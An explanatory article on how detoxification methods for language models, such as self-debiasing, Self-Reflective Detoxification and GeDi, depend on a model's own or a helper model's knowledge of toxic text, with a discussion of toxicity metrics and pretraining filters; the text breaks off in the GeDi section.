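# Detoxification methods that depend on a language model's knowledge of toxic text

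## Toxic text, filtering and detoxification

Detoxification is any change to a language model, or to the way a program picks words from it, that lowers the rate of toxic output. Toxic text means rude, hateful, threatening or obscene language. The steered model is the model that a detoxification method is meant to change. Several of these methods need some part of the system to have a representation of toxic language, such as insults and threats, before they can steer away from it. Developers also try to keep toxic text out of the training data, and the two efforts may interfere with each other.

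### How a base model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into the next-token distribution, the probabilities of every possible next token:

$$P(X_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_t[v]}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_t[u]}}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $z_t[v]$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by about 2.7, so a small adjustment can change the output. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Experimenters usually exclude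 the least likely tokens before drawing. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and stopped after 20 tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has not yet been tuned for instructions or safety. It sets the model's parameters so that the model gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This objective does not reward politeness, so when a page contains a slur, a model scores better if it predicts the slur.

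The web contains enough toxic text to affect what language models generate. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over two collections of pages that Reddit users had linked to. It marked as toxic 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% of those in WebText, the corpus on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined. Gehman and colleagues then had five models generate text without a prompt. For each model, the expected highest toxicity score among 100 attempts was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-1, whose training books also scored high, passed 0.5 in the fewest attempts. CTRL scored lowest when its control token specified Wikipedia-style text.

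### How experiments measure toxicity

The classifier in that study was Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 on several attributes. The main one is toxicity, which covers remarks that would probably drive others out of a conversation because they are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The others include threats, profanity, sexually explicit language and attacks on someone's identity. Most experiments count a text as toxic when its toxicity score reaches 0.5. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) count 241 papers that use or study the service.

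To compare models, Gehman and colleagues built a dataset that shares its name with their paper. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half is the prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. Some 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by themselves and 77,000 are not. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, Perspective API scores them, and two numbers summarise the result:

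- *Average maximum toxicity* is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. These are worst-case measures over 25 continuations per prompt, so the typical output is less toxic than they suggest. If each continuation independently has a chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is $1-(1-p)^{25}$, which reaches 0.48 when $p$ is only about 2.6%. The true average is somewhat higher because prompts differ in risk. The worst case is still arguably the right thing to watch for a service that answers millions of people.

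Gehman and colleagues used the same measures to test where toxicity comes from, in an experiment better suited to the question than a comparison of five quite different models. When they continued GPT-2's pretraining on documents with low toxicity scores, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Continuing on toxic documents raised it to 0.77. Both runs started from the same model, so the choice of text caused the difference in toxicity.

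*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers subtler hostility than RealToxicityPrompts, which contains plenty of swearing. It consists of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3. About half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slur. A typical toxic statement claims that a group was bred for sport and little else. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples in a checked subset as hate speech, but existing classifiers rated some of them as neutral. The classifiers also flagged the harmless sentence "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as toxic.

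A method could score perfectly on all of this by making the model emit gibberish, so experiments also need a measure of cost. The usual one is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises. Researchers use it in two ways. Liu and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predict the steered model's output, on the assumption that fluent text is easier to predict. Output from unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25.45. Other researchers measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Neither perplexity can be inferred from the other, and both are only rough signs of lost fluency.

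### What Perspective API gets wrong

The main weakness of the classifier, Perspective API, is that it finds more toxicity than people do. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, gave crowdworkers the attribute definitions from their experiment and asked them to rate continuations of 100 prompts. For ordinary GPT-2 XL output, Perspective API found a given attribute in 43.8% of continuations on average, and the human raters in 25.2%. Schick and colleagues describe this as about twice as often, although the averages give a ratio nearer 1.7. The ratio ranged from about 1.3 for identity attacks to 2.3 for threats. The human ratings are not fully reliable either, since the crowdworkers agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

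Part of the gap may come from the scale. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic. The scores therefore probably overcount toxic text where it makes up less than half of the total. The classifier also seems less accurate on machine-written text. Its scores correlated with the judgements of Gehman and colleagues at 0.83 on web documents, but at 0.65 on text from GPT-2.

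Jigsaw's Perspective API also misses toxic text. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that it caught 51% of the toxic pages in a set of 491 web pages that experts had labelled by hand. The test was harsh because it included health misinformation and encouragement of self-harm, which Jigsaw never built the service to find.

Scores also drift over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier over the years without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a newer version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%, and rescoring changed the order of the 37 models on a well-known toxicity leaderboard. Toxicity probabilities from 2020 and 2023 are therefore not on the same scale. Comparisons within a single paper are much more reliable, because one version of the classifier scored every method.

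As of early December 2026, Perspective API still runs, but it will stay active only until December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. From January, nobody will be able to score new output on the scale that most of the detoxification literature uses. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, but this preserves a baseline only for old text. They found no replacement that has both a clear definition of what it measures and fixed versions. The most popular open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments.

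### Pretraining filters

A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that removes documents or tokens from the corpus before training starts. The simplest is a word blocklist. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used one to build C4, a cleaned web corpus that Google used to train its T5 models. They deleted every page that contained even one word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words".

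Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (under 8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (about 21%). The removed pages were much longer than average, as one would expect, since a longer page has more chances to fail the rule. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into largely sexual clusters; other clusters were about medicine, law or politics. The rule also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model assigned to African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it assigned to White-aligned English.

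C4's blocklist still leaves a great deal of hostile text in place. The list was created to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocompletions, and much of it is sexual vocabulary. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages each from C4 and from Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind it. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, but the share of pages promoting hatred or violence did not fall. It was 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in C4. This share can rise even as the number of such pages drops, because C4's other rules remove so much boilerplate. On C4's 365 million documents, 0.3% is roughly a million pages. GPT-4o's labels were not very reliable in this category, so the figure is good only to an order of magnitude, but it is still far from zero. A blocklist would also miss nearly all the toxic statements in ToxiGen.

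Some developers filter by web address before looking at any text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address.

A document classifier scores each page as a whole, and pages above a threshold are dropped. Some developers have used Perspective API for this, so the same tool may filter a model's training data and later score its output, making the same kinds of errors both times. Mendu and colleagues trained their own classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages labeled by GPT-4o. It caught 81% of toxic pages overall but only 44% of those promoting hatred or violence. News reports that quote hateful remarks were a main source of error. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers. All four often missed explicit hate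 speech, and human annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That percentage comes from two annotators and 500 sentences, which the team chose partly because automated systems disagreed about them, so it does not describe the web at large.

A token classifier marks individual tokens, and the developer withholds only those from training and keeps the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this removes as much of an unwanted capability as document filtering does, with less harm to other capabilities. Token filtering also became more effective as they scaled up. Filtering by token ought to help with cases like a quoted slur in a news report, but their results do not establish this because they targeted dangerous capabilities rather than rude language.

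Datasets described as "filtered" vary widely in what toxic text they still contain. Training on C4 exposes a model to less pornography than training on the raw web, but probably to about as high a proportion of hateful pages.

### Where knowledge of toxicity can sit

Any method that steers a language model away from toxic text needs a way to tell toxic text from harmless text. This knowledge can come from the steered model itself. A base model that can predict a threat has some information about what threats look like, and a method can use that information to steer the model's output away from them. The knowledge can also come from a helper model, a second and usually smaller language model whose predictions adjust those of the steered model. The helper has its own pretraining and often further training on toxic comments. Other methods rely on sources other than language models, either human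 labels on comments or a classifier that a company trained on such labels.

Detoxification methods mix these sources, and the mixture matters more than a method's name would lead readers to expect. Labelled comments can teach a helper model something new, or they can serve only to locate a distinction inside the steered model. In the second case, the labels are of little use if the steered model doesn't already make that distinction.

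Which detoxification methods would still work if a perfect filter had removed all toxic text from the steered model's training data? The filter would not affect human labels or a helper model pretrained on the ordinary web. But the steered model's own knowledge of toxic text, which some methods use, would be gone or at least much weaker, unless the model could piece it together from harmless text. No developer has such a filter, although researchers have pretrained otherwise similar models with and without text from the forum 4chan, which allows a partial test.

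## Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing

In 2021, Schick and colleagues proposed a way to detoxify a language model using only what the model had learned in pretraining. The user supplies a short description of the unwanted text, such as "a threat". The method needs no labelled comments, helper model or further training. Schick and colleagues first measured how well a model recognises toxic text when prompted to, an ability they call self-diagnosis. They then built a decoding rule, self-debiasing, that uses the same knowledge to make toxic words less likely.

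### Self-diagnosis

The self-diagnosis prompt puts a text in quotation marks, adds a question about it and ends with the word "Answer:". For the text "I'm going to hunt you down!", the question might be "Does the above text contain a threat?" The model then computes its next-token distribution, in which only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" matter:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x, y))}{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x, y)) + p_M(\text{No} \mid \text{sdg}(x, y))}$$

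Here $x$ is the text, $y$ is the description of the attribute, $\text{sdg}(x,y)$ is the completed prompt and $p_M$ is the model's probability for the next word. Dividing by the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities discards the probability of all other words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.75, even though the model would continue with some other word with a probability of 0.96.

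Schick and colleagues tested this on six of Perspective API's attributes, using sentences that GPT-2 had written for RealToxicityPrompts. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 sentences with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and counted the attribute as present when the score was above 50%. They used 2,000 development examples to choose the cut-off for the models' own scores. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of T5, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text.

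Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%, and the largest T5, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. The correlation between the model's scores and Perspective API's was 0.51 for GPT2-XL and 0.74 for the largest T5.

The test uses sentences from the two ends of the scale, which makes it easier than sorting borderline remarks. But some of the models' apparent errors may be Perspective API's errors. On the toxicity attribute alone, GPT2-XL's scores correlated with Perspective API's at 0.64. Human judgements of GPT-2's text correlated with Perspective API's scores about as well in the study by Gehman and colleagues.

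*Scaling Language Models* (2021) later reported the same trend in a larger family of models, DeepMind's Gopher, on comments written by people. Each model was given up to 20 labelled comments in the prompt and then classified a new one. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The smaller models scored about 0.5 or below. The largest reached about 0.76, well below classifiers trained for the task.

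The prompt's wording also affects the result. Schick and colleagues found that "true" and "false" worked about as well as "Yes" and "No", and that swapping individual words in the template changed little, but removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse. When the prompt described the attribute only as "toxic language", the smaller models did no better than chance, and they concluded that these models do not learn enough about toxicity in pretraining. But the description "offensive, abusive or hateful language" improved the smaller models' accuracy, so part of the problem was probably the word "toxic" rather than a failure to recognise insults. Accuracy measured with a prompt is only a lower bound on how well a model separates toxic from harmless text internally.

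### How self-debiasing changes the next word

Self-diagnosis works only on text that already exists. A program could generate many continuations and discard the ones that the model flags, but this wastes computation and fails when nearly every continuation is toxic. Self-debiasing acts earlier, on each token before the program picks it:

1. The model computes its ordinary next-token distribution for the text so far, $p_M(w \mid x)$.
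2. The program puts a sentence in front of the text that invites the unwanted content: "The following text contains a threat:". The model computes a second distribution, $p_M(w \mid \text{sdb}(x,y))$.
3. The program subtracts the second probability of each word from the first.
4. Words that became more likely after the invitation lose probability. The program leaves the others alone and then rescales everything to sum to 1.

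The difference in step 3 is

$$\Delta(w, x, y) = p_M(w \mid x) - p_M(w \mid \text{sdb}(x, y))$$

and the new distribution is

$$\tilde{p}_M(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(\Delta(w,x,y)) \cdot p_M(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \geq 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The decay constant $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. Schick and colleagues never let $\alpha$ fall below 0.01 in their experiments, because perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to even one word that occurs. The same problem would arise with the simpler method of setting $\alpha$ to zero for every word with a negative difference.

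Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.20 in the ordinary distribution and 0.35 after the invitation, a difference of −0.15. With $\lambda = 10$, the program multiplies the insult's ordinary probability by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22, which gives 0.045. If no other word loses probability, rescaling raises this to about 0.05, a quarter of the original probability. With $\lambda = 100$, the factor is held at its minimum of 0.01, and the insult's final probability is about 0.0025.

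Suppose the model has never learned which words go with the description. The invitation then doesn't change its prediction, so both probabilities are 0.20 and their difference is zero. The factor is 1 at any value of $\lambda$, so a higher steering strength cannot make up for the missing knowledge.

Self-debiasing can also fail in a model that does have knowledge of toxic text. Schick and colleagues give an example in which the prompt, from a police report, ends just as a man begins to threaten someone. With $\lambda = 10$, the steered GPT2-XL wrote exactly the same death threat as the unsteered one. The method relies on a difference between the model's predictions with and without an invitation to write toxic text, and a sufficiently toxic prompt can remove that difference. Here, the prompt had probably already made a threat so likely that the invitation could add little.

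Because the rule uses the absolute difference between probabilities, it also suppresses rare words only weakly. A slur that rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.010, has a difference of only −0.009, so it keeps 91% of its probability with $\lambda = 10$ and 41% with $\lambda = 100$. But the higher setting strongly suppresses common words whose probability rises slightly. A harmless word that moves from 0.30 to 0.34 keeps 67% of its probability at $\lambda = 10$ and under 2% at $\lambda = 100$. This fits Schick and colleagues' observations that the method often suppresses harmless words and that perplexity rises at high settings.

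Self-debiasing invites toxic text in order to avoid it, partly because models of the time handled negation poorly, so a prompt such as "the following text does not contain a threat" might not have worked. Schick and colleagues also argue that directly requesting nontoxic text would disturb the output more. If a sentence is introduced as "not racist", readers expect it to have something to do with race, and "the sun is shining" becomes an unlikely continuation. Self-debiasing avoids this side effect because it preserves the relative probabilities of words that the invitation doesn't make more likely. Some contrastive decoding methods also use a prompt that invites toxic text.

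To steer away from several attributes at once, the program computes a separate difference for each description and uses the lowest. Each description needs another run of the model for every token, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the list. The rule also evaluates each word using only the text before it, so it can't account for later words that would make a sentence with a harsh word harmless.

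### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Schick and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many models to toxic output. The model wrote one 20-token continuation per prompt by beam search, which follows a few of the most probable continuations in parallel and keeps the best. The table shows the share of continuations that Perspective API scored at 50% or more, so the results are not comparable with worst-of-25 figures. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia articles.

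| Setting | Average over six attributes | Toxicity alone | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 39.4% | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Blocklist of 403 words | 27.2% | 44.5% | not given |
| Blocklist and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 22.2% | 36.5% | not given |
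| Further training on non-toxic text | 32.8% | 51.5% | 18.8 |
| Further training and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 25.0% | 40.8% | 18.9 |

At the lowest setting, self-debiasing removed about a quarter of the unwanted output with almost no increase in perplexity. The highest setting removed more than half but raised perplexity by 22%. Blocking 403 words did about as well as $\lambda = 10$, but it also bans those words where they are harmless. Self-debiasing reduced toxic output further when Schick and colleagues added it to the blocklist or to the extra training, so it must catch some text that the other two methods miss.

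They also replaced the full descriptions with single keywords such as "rude", "racist" and "violent". With keywords and $\lambda = 100$, the average was 22.3%, worse than with the full descriptions at $\lambda = 50$, and perplexity was slightly higher. GPT2-XL evidently used the longer descriptions, which one would not expect if the method only picked up words that often occur near "rude".

Human raters also found less unwanted content in the steered continuations. On 100 of the prompts, with $\lambda = 100$, the share of continuations in which they found a given attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. With Perspective API, the share fell from 43.8% to 19.7% on the same continuations. The raters judged 87.0% of the steered continuations fluent, compared with 83.3% of the ordinary ones, and 91.0% coherent, compared with 86.3%. The higher perplexity therefore did not correspond to worse writing,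 at least within 20 tokens.

### Does self-debiasing depend on exposure to toxic text?

A model that uses its own knowledge to avoid toxic text might be easier to steer if it was trained on more of that text. Schick and colleagues offered this hypothesis after an experiment with BERT and RoBERTa, two families of models that predict hidden words in a sentence. BERT's developers trained it on Wikipedia and books, and RoBERTa's developers added web pages from OpenWebText, which probably contains much more biased text.

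Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that differ in a few words. In each pair, one sentence is more stereotyping than the other. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns the more stereotyping sentence a higher likelihood, so 50% is ideal. The researchers adapted the invitation to the task (for example, "The following text discriminates against people because of their religion:") and set $\lambda$ to 50.

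| Model | Unsteered score | Self-debiased score | Gain in points | Share of the excess over 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 35% |
| BERT-large | 59.7 | 56.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| RoBERTa-large | 65.5 | 58.8 | 6.7 | 43% |

RoBERTa gained about twice as many points as either BERT model, and Schick and colleagues suggest that its greater exposure to biased text made it better at self-diagnosis. But RoBERTa also had more bias to remove, and its lead is much smaller when the gain is measured as a share of each model's initial distance from 50% (last column). RoBERTa may instead have understood the self-debiasing prompt better because OpenWebText also contains plenty of ordinary writing.

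An independent test did not consistently reproduce RoBERTa's advantage. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy ran self-debiasing on the base-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021). On CrowS-Pairs, BERT gained more than RoBERTa on gender (5.0 points against 3.1) and race (5.6 against 1.2). RoBERTa gained more on religion (8.6 against 6.7), but that category has only 105 pairs, so the difference amounts to two pairs. On StereoSet, a larger test of stereotypes, the models' gains differed by at most one point, and neither consistently gained more. Meade and colleagues used smaller models and scored sentences differently, so their test is not an exact replication.

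They found self-debiasing the strongest of the five methods they compared, with little damage to the models' predictions. But they warn that a model choosing at random would get the ideal score of 50%, so a method can appear to remove bias by making the model worse. CrowS-Pairs also measures stereotypes, which need not involve rude language. RoBERTa's larger gain is therefore rather weak evidence that training on more toxic text makes a model easier to steer.

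The T5 result is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, that more toxic text in pretraining means better self-diagnosis. T5 was the best model in the study at self-diagnosis, yet its developers had pretrained it on C4, which was filtered with a word blocklist. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 0.6% of documents in C4 are toxic, compared with 4.3% in GPT-2's training corpus.

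T5 and GPT-2 differ in more than their training data. The largest T5 has about seven times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, and self-diagnosis improved with size within both families. T5 also processes its input in both directions, so its representation of each word can depend on the words that follow, including the question. Either difference might mask a decline in self-diagnosis caused by training on less toxic text.

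The toxic 0.6% of C4 still amounts to about 2.2 million documents. Welbl and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and measured its output with RealToxicityPrompts. Without a prompt, its toxicity probability was 0.16, about half of GPT-2's 0.33. With toxic prompts, it was 0.87, almost the same as GPT-2's 0.88. The GPT-2 figures come from an earlier study by Gehman and colleagues, so small differences mean little. But C4 clearly contained enough toxic text for the model to learn to continue toxic prompts.

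A model may therefore need only a little exposure. The developers of umT5, a multilingual relative of T5, changed their blocklist filter to let through a random 0.1% of the pages with listed words (*UniMax*, 2023). They wanted the model to have at least minimal exposure to every term and expected this to help with tasks such as toxicity detection, but they give this as a reason for the design, not as a measured result.

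The studies of T5, BERT and RoBERTa cannot separate the effect of exposure to toxic text from the effects of model size, architecture and the amount of ordinary text. The later experiments with 4chan text control for these differences better and include a test of prompting.

### From GPT-2 to instruction-tuned models

Later researchers also used a model's own knowledge of toxic text, but in training rather than decoding. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Large the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, collected about 130,000 continuations and tuned GPT-2 Small on them to create a toxic helper model. During generation, the program takes the steered model's $k$ most probable tokens and favours those to which the toxic helper assigns the lowest probability.

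With $k = 10$, the average toxicity score fell from 49.2 to 26.1 out of 100 on toxic prompts, and from 21.6 to 14.0 on ordinary creative-writing prompts. Generation slowed moderately, from 0.043 to 0.061 seconds per token.

The loss of quality is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues ignored the probabilities the steered model assigned to the $k$ candidates, and they measured variety of wording but not perplexity or human opinion. One of their hand-picked examples is the fragment "This week has reminded white folks everywhere." Steered output on toxic prompts also mentioned minority groups about half as often as ordinary output.

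In this design, the prompts came from a dataset scored by Perspective API, but GPT-2 generated every continuation that the helper learned from. If GPT-2 had continued toxic prompts with harmless text, it would have produced no toxic corpus, and the method would have had nothing to steer away from.

*CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) aims to have a model clean up a toxic prompt before continuing it. The paper first tests whether existing models can find the toxic parts of a prompt after seeing a few worked examples. GPT2-XL found 3.8% of the toxic segments, Llama 2 7B found 12.5% and Mistral-7B-Instruct found 13.1%. These figures are far below GPT2-XL's 72.7% accuracy at self-diagnosis, but marking the exact words at fault is a different and much harder task than answering yes or no about a whole text.

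Tang and colleagues therefore built their training data with outside tools. They used a purpose-built network to find toxic segments, another model to fill in replacements, and Perspective API to select the least toxic of several continuations. They then tuned each language model to perform all these steps itself. On toxic prompts, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 80.5% to 17.0%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 79.0% to 6.0%. The tuned models run without the outside tools, but they learned much of the knowledge they use from them. Because Perspective API was used both to select the training examples and to score the results, these figures probably overstate the improvement.

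### Self-Reflective Detoxification

By January 2026, instruction-tuned models were good enough at judging and rewriting text for Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, to leave out those tools. Their method, Self-Reflective Detoxification, has the steered model build its own training set:

1. The model continues 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen and then picks out the expressions in its own output that it classes as toxic. The most frequent words become a "signal list", usually of 50 words. The top five for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were "hate", "lazy", "terrible", "dumb" and "stupid".
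2. The model continues more prompts, word by word. Whenever it produces a word on the list, the program has it answer yes or no to whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text without the offensive content and carries on from the rewritten version. The program stores the original and the rewrite as a pair.
4. The researchers tune the model on the pairs so that it comes to prefer the rewrites.

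The yes/no check applies self-diagnosis in a new setting. Schick and colleagues had rejected checking finished text as too wasteful for everyday generation. Zhang and colleagues run the checks only while building the training set, and use the signal list to reduce the number of checks. For 3,000 prompts, the process took between 3 and 6.5 hours on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The tuning in step 4 uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, let $r(y)$ be the amount by which tuning has raised the answer's log-probability:

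$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With a rewrite $y_w$ and a toxic original $y_l$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the rewrite's probability rises relative to its probability under the frozen copy, or as the toxic original's relative probability falls. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Unlike self-debiasing, this method changes the model's parameters, so the tuned model runs at normal speed.

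Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 4,000 ToxiGen prompts that they had kept out of training. They also tuned the same models on two existing sets of paired sentences: ParaDetox, in which people wrote the polite versions, and DetoxLLM, in which ChatGPT did. The table gives the share of outputs that Perspective API scored above 50%.

| Model | Before tuning | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | The model's own pairs |
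|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The models' own pairs worked best in every case, but they had an advantage because their prompts came from the same dataset as the test. When Zhang and colleagues tested the tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on text from ParaDetox instead, toxic output fell only from 9.2% to 7.3%. The side effects seem mild. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose slightly for all four models, while perplexity rose for three.

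The method still uses some human guidance, since the rewriting prompt contains three worked examples of polite rephrasing. But the model itself judges which texts need rewriting. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model may not benefit from their method if it can't reliably detect and revise toxic text. Self-debiasing depends on the model in the same way, which is why it fails when both probabilities are equal.

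Zhang and colleagues measured this ability on 10,000 ToxiGen texts, where the base model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.734 and its instruction-tuned version had 0.995. The base model may have separated toxic from harmless text quite well even before instruction tuning, but answered "toxic" too readily. It missed no toxic text and called 53% of the harmless texts toxic, and those two error rates give an AUC of 0.734 when the only output is a yes or a no. Schick and colleagues had guarded against this problem by choosing a cut-off on development examples, but Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparable adjustment.

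The tuned models are also worse at recognising hostility in general than the near-perfect score suggests. Some ToxiGen texts contain several statements of the same kind, which makes them easier to classify than a single remark. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.689 on a set of real tweets with implicit hate speech, compared with 0.929 on ToxiGen. Tuning it on its own pairs raised its AUC on the tweets to only 0.709.

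Tuning may also have added some knowledge of toxic text, because developers often include examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals at that stage. A model pretrained on heavily filtered text could therefore learn what an insult looks like during tuning, before anyone applied Self-Reflective Detoxification to it. Testing this would require an instruction-tuned model whose pretraining data contained almost no toxic text, but Zhang and colleagues used ordinary Llama and Qwen models.

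## GeDi: guiding a model with a class-conditional language model

Self-debiasing and Self-Reflective Detoxification both fail if the steered model cannot distinguish toxic text from harmless text. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a separate language model on labelled comments to make that distinction. The method, whose name is short for "generative discriminator", uses this helper model to classify every token that the steered model might write next.

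### A language model as a classifier

The helper is a class-conditional language model. During tuning, each text begins with a control code, a short marker for the text's class, here toxic or non-toxic. The model learns to predict what follows each code, so one set of parameters gives two next-token distributions. After "You are such a", the toxic code should make insults more likely, and the non-toxic code should favour words like "help". CTRL, which had the lowest toxicity in the unprompted test by Gehman and colleagues, also uses control codes, but there the large model itself has to learn them, while in GeDi only the helper does.

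The probability of a whole text under code $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{t} P_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)$$

Bayes' rule turns this around, from the probability of the text given the class to the probability of the class given the text:

$$P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c')}$$

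Here $P(c)$ is the prior, the probability of the class before seeing the text, and the sum runs over the two codes. The formula works for unfinished text because a language model assigns a probability to every partial sequence.

An ordinary classifier returns one score per text, so to compare all possible next tokens, it would have to run once with each candidate attached to the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so that means 50,257 runs for every token written. A class-conditional model needs two runs, one per code, because each run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The program multiplies these probabilities by the probability of the text so far, which it has kept from earlier steps, and applies Bayes' rule to each candidate.

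### Weighting and filtering the candidates

The program then combines the helper's class probabilities with the next-token distribution of the steered model, $P_{LM}$:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P_\theta(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

When $c$ is the non-toxic class, a token keeps more of its probability the more non-toxic the text looks with that token included. The exponent $\omega$ sets the steering strength, and at 0 the helper has no effect.

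In the following invented example, the two classes have equal priors, and the text so far is equally likely under both codes.

| Next word | Probability under toxic code | Probability under non-toxic code | Chance that the text is non-toxic | The same, squared (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.0023 |
| Neutral word | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.667 | 0.444 |

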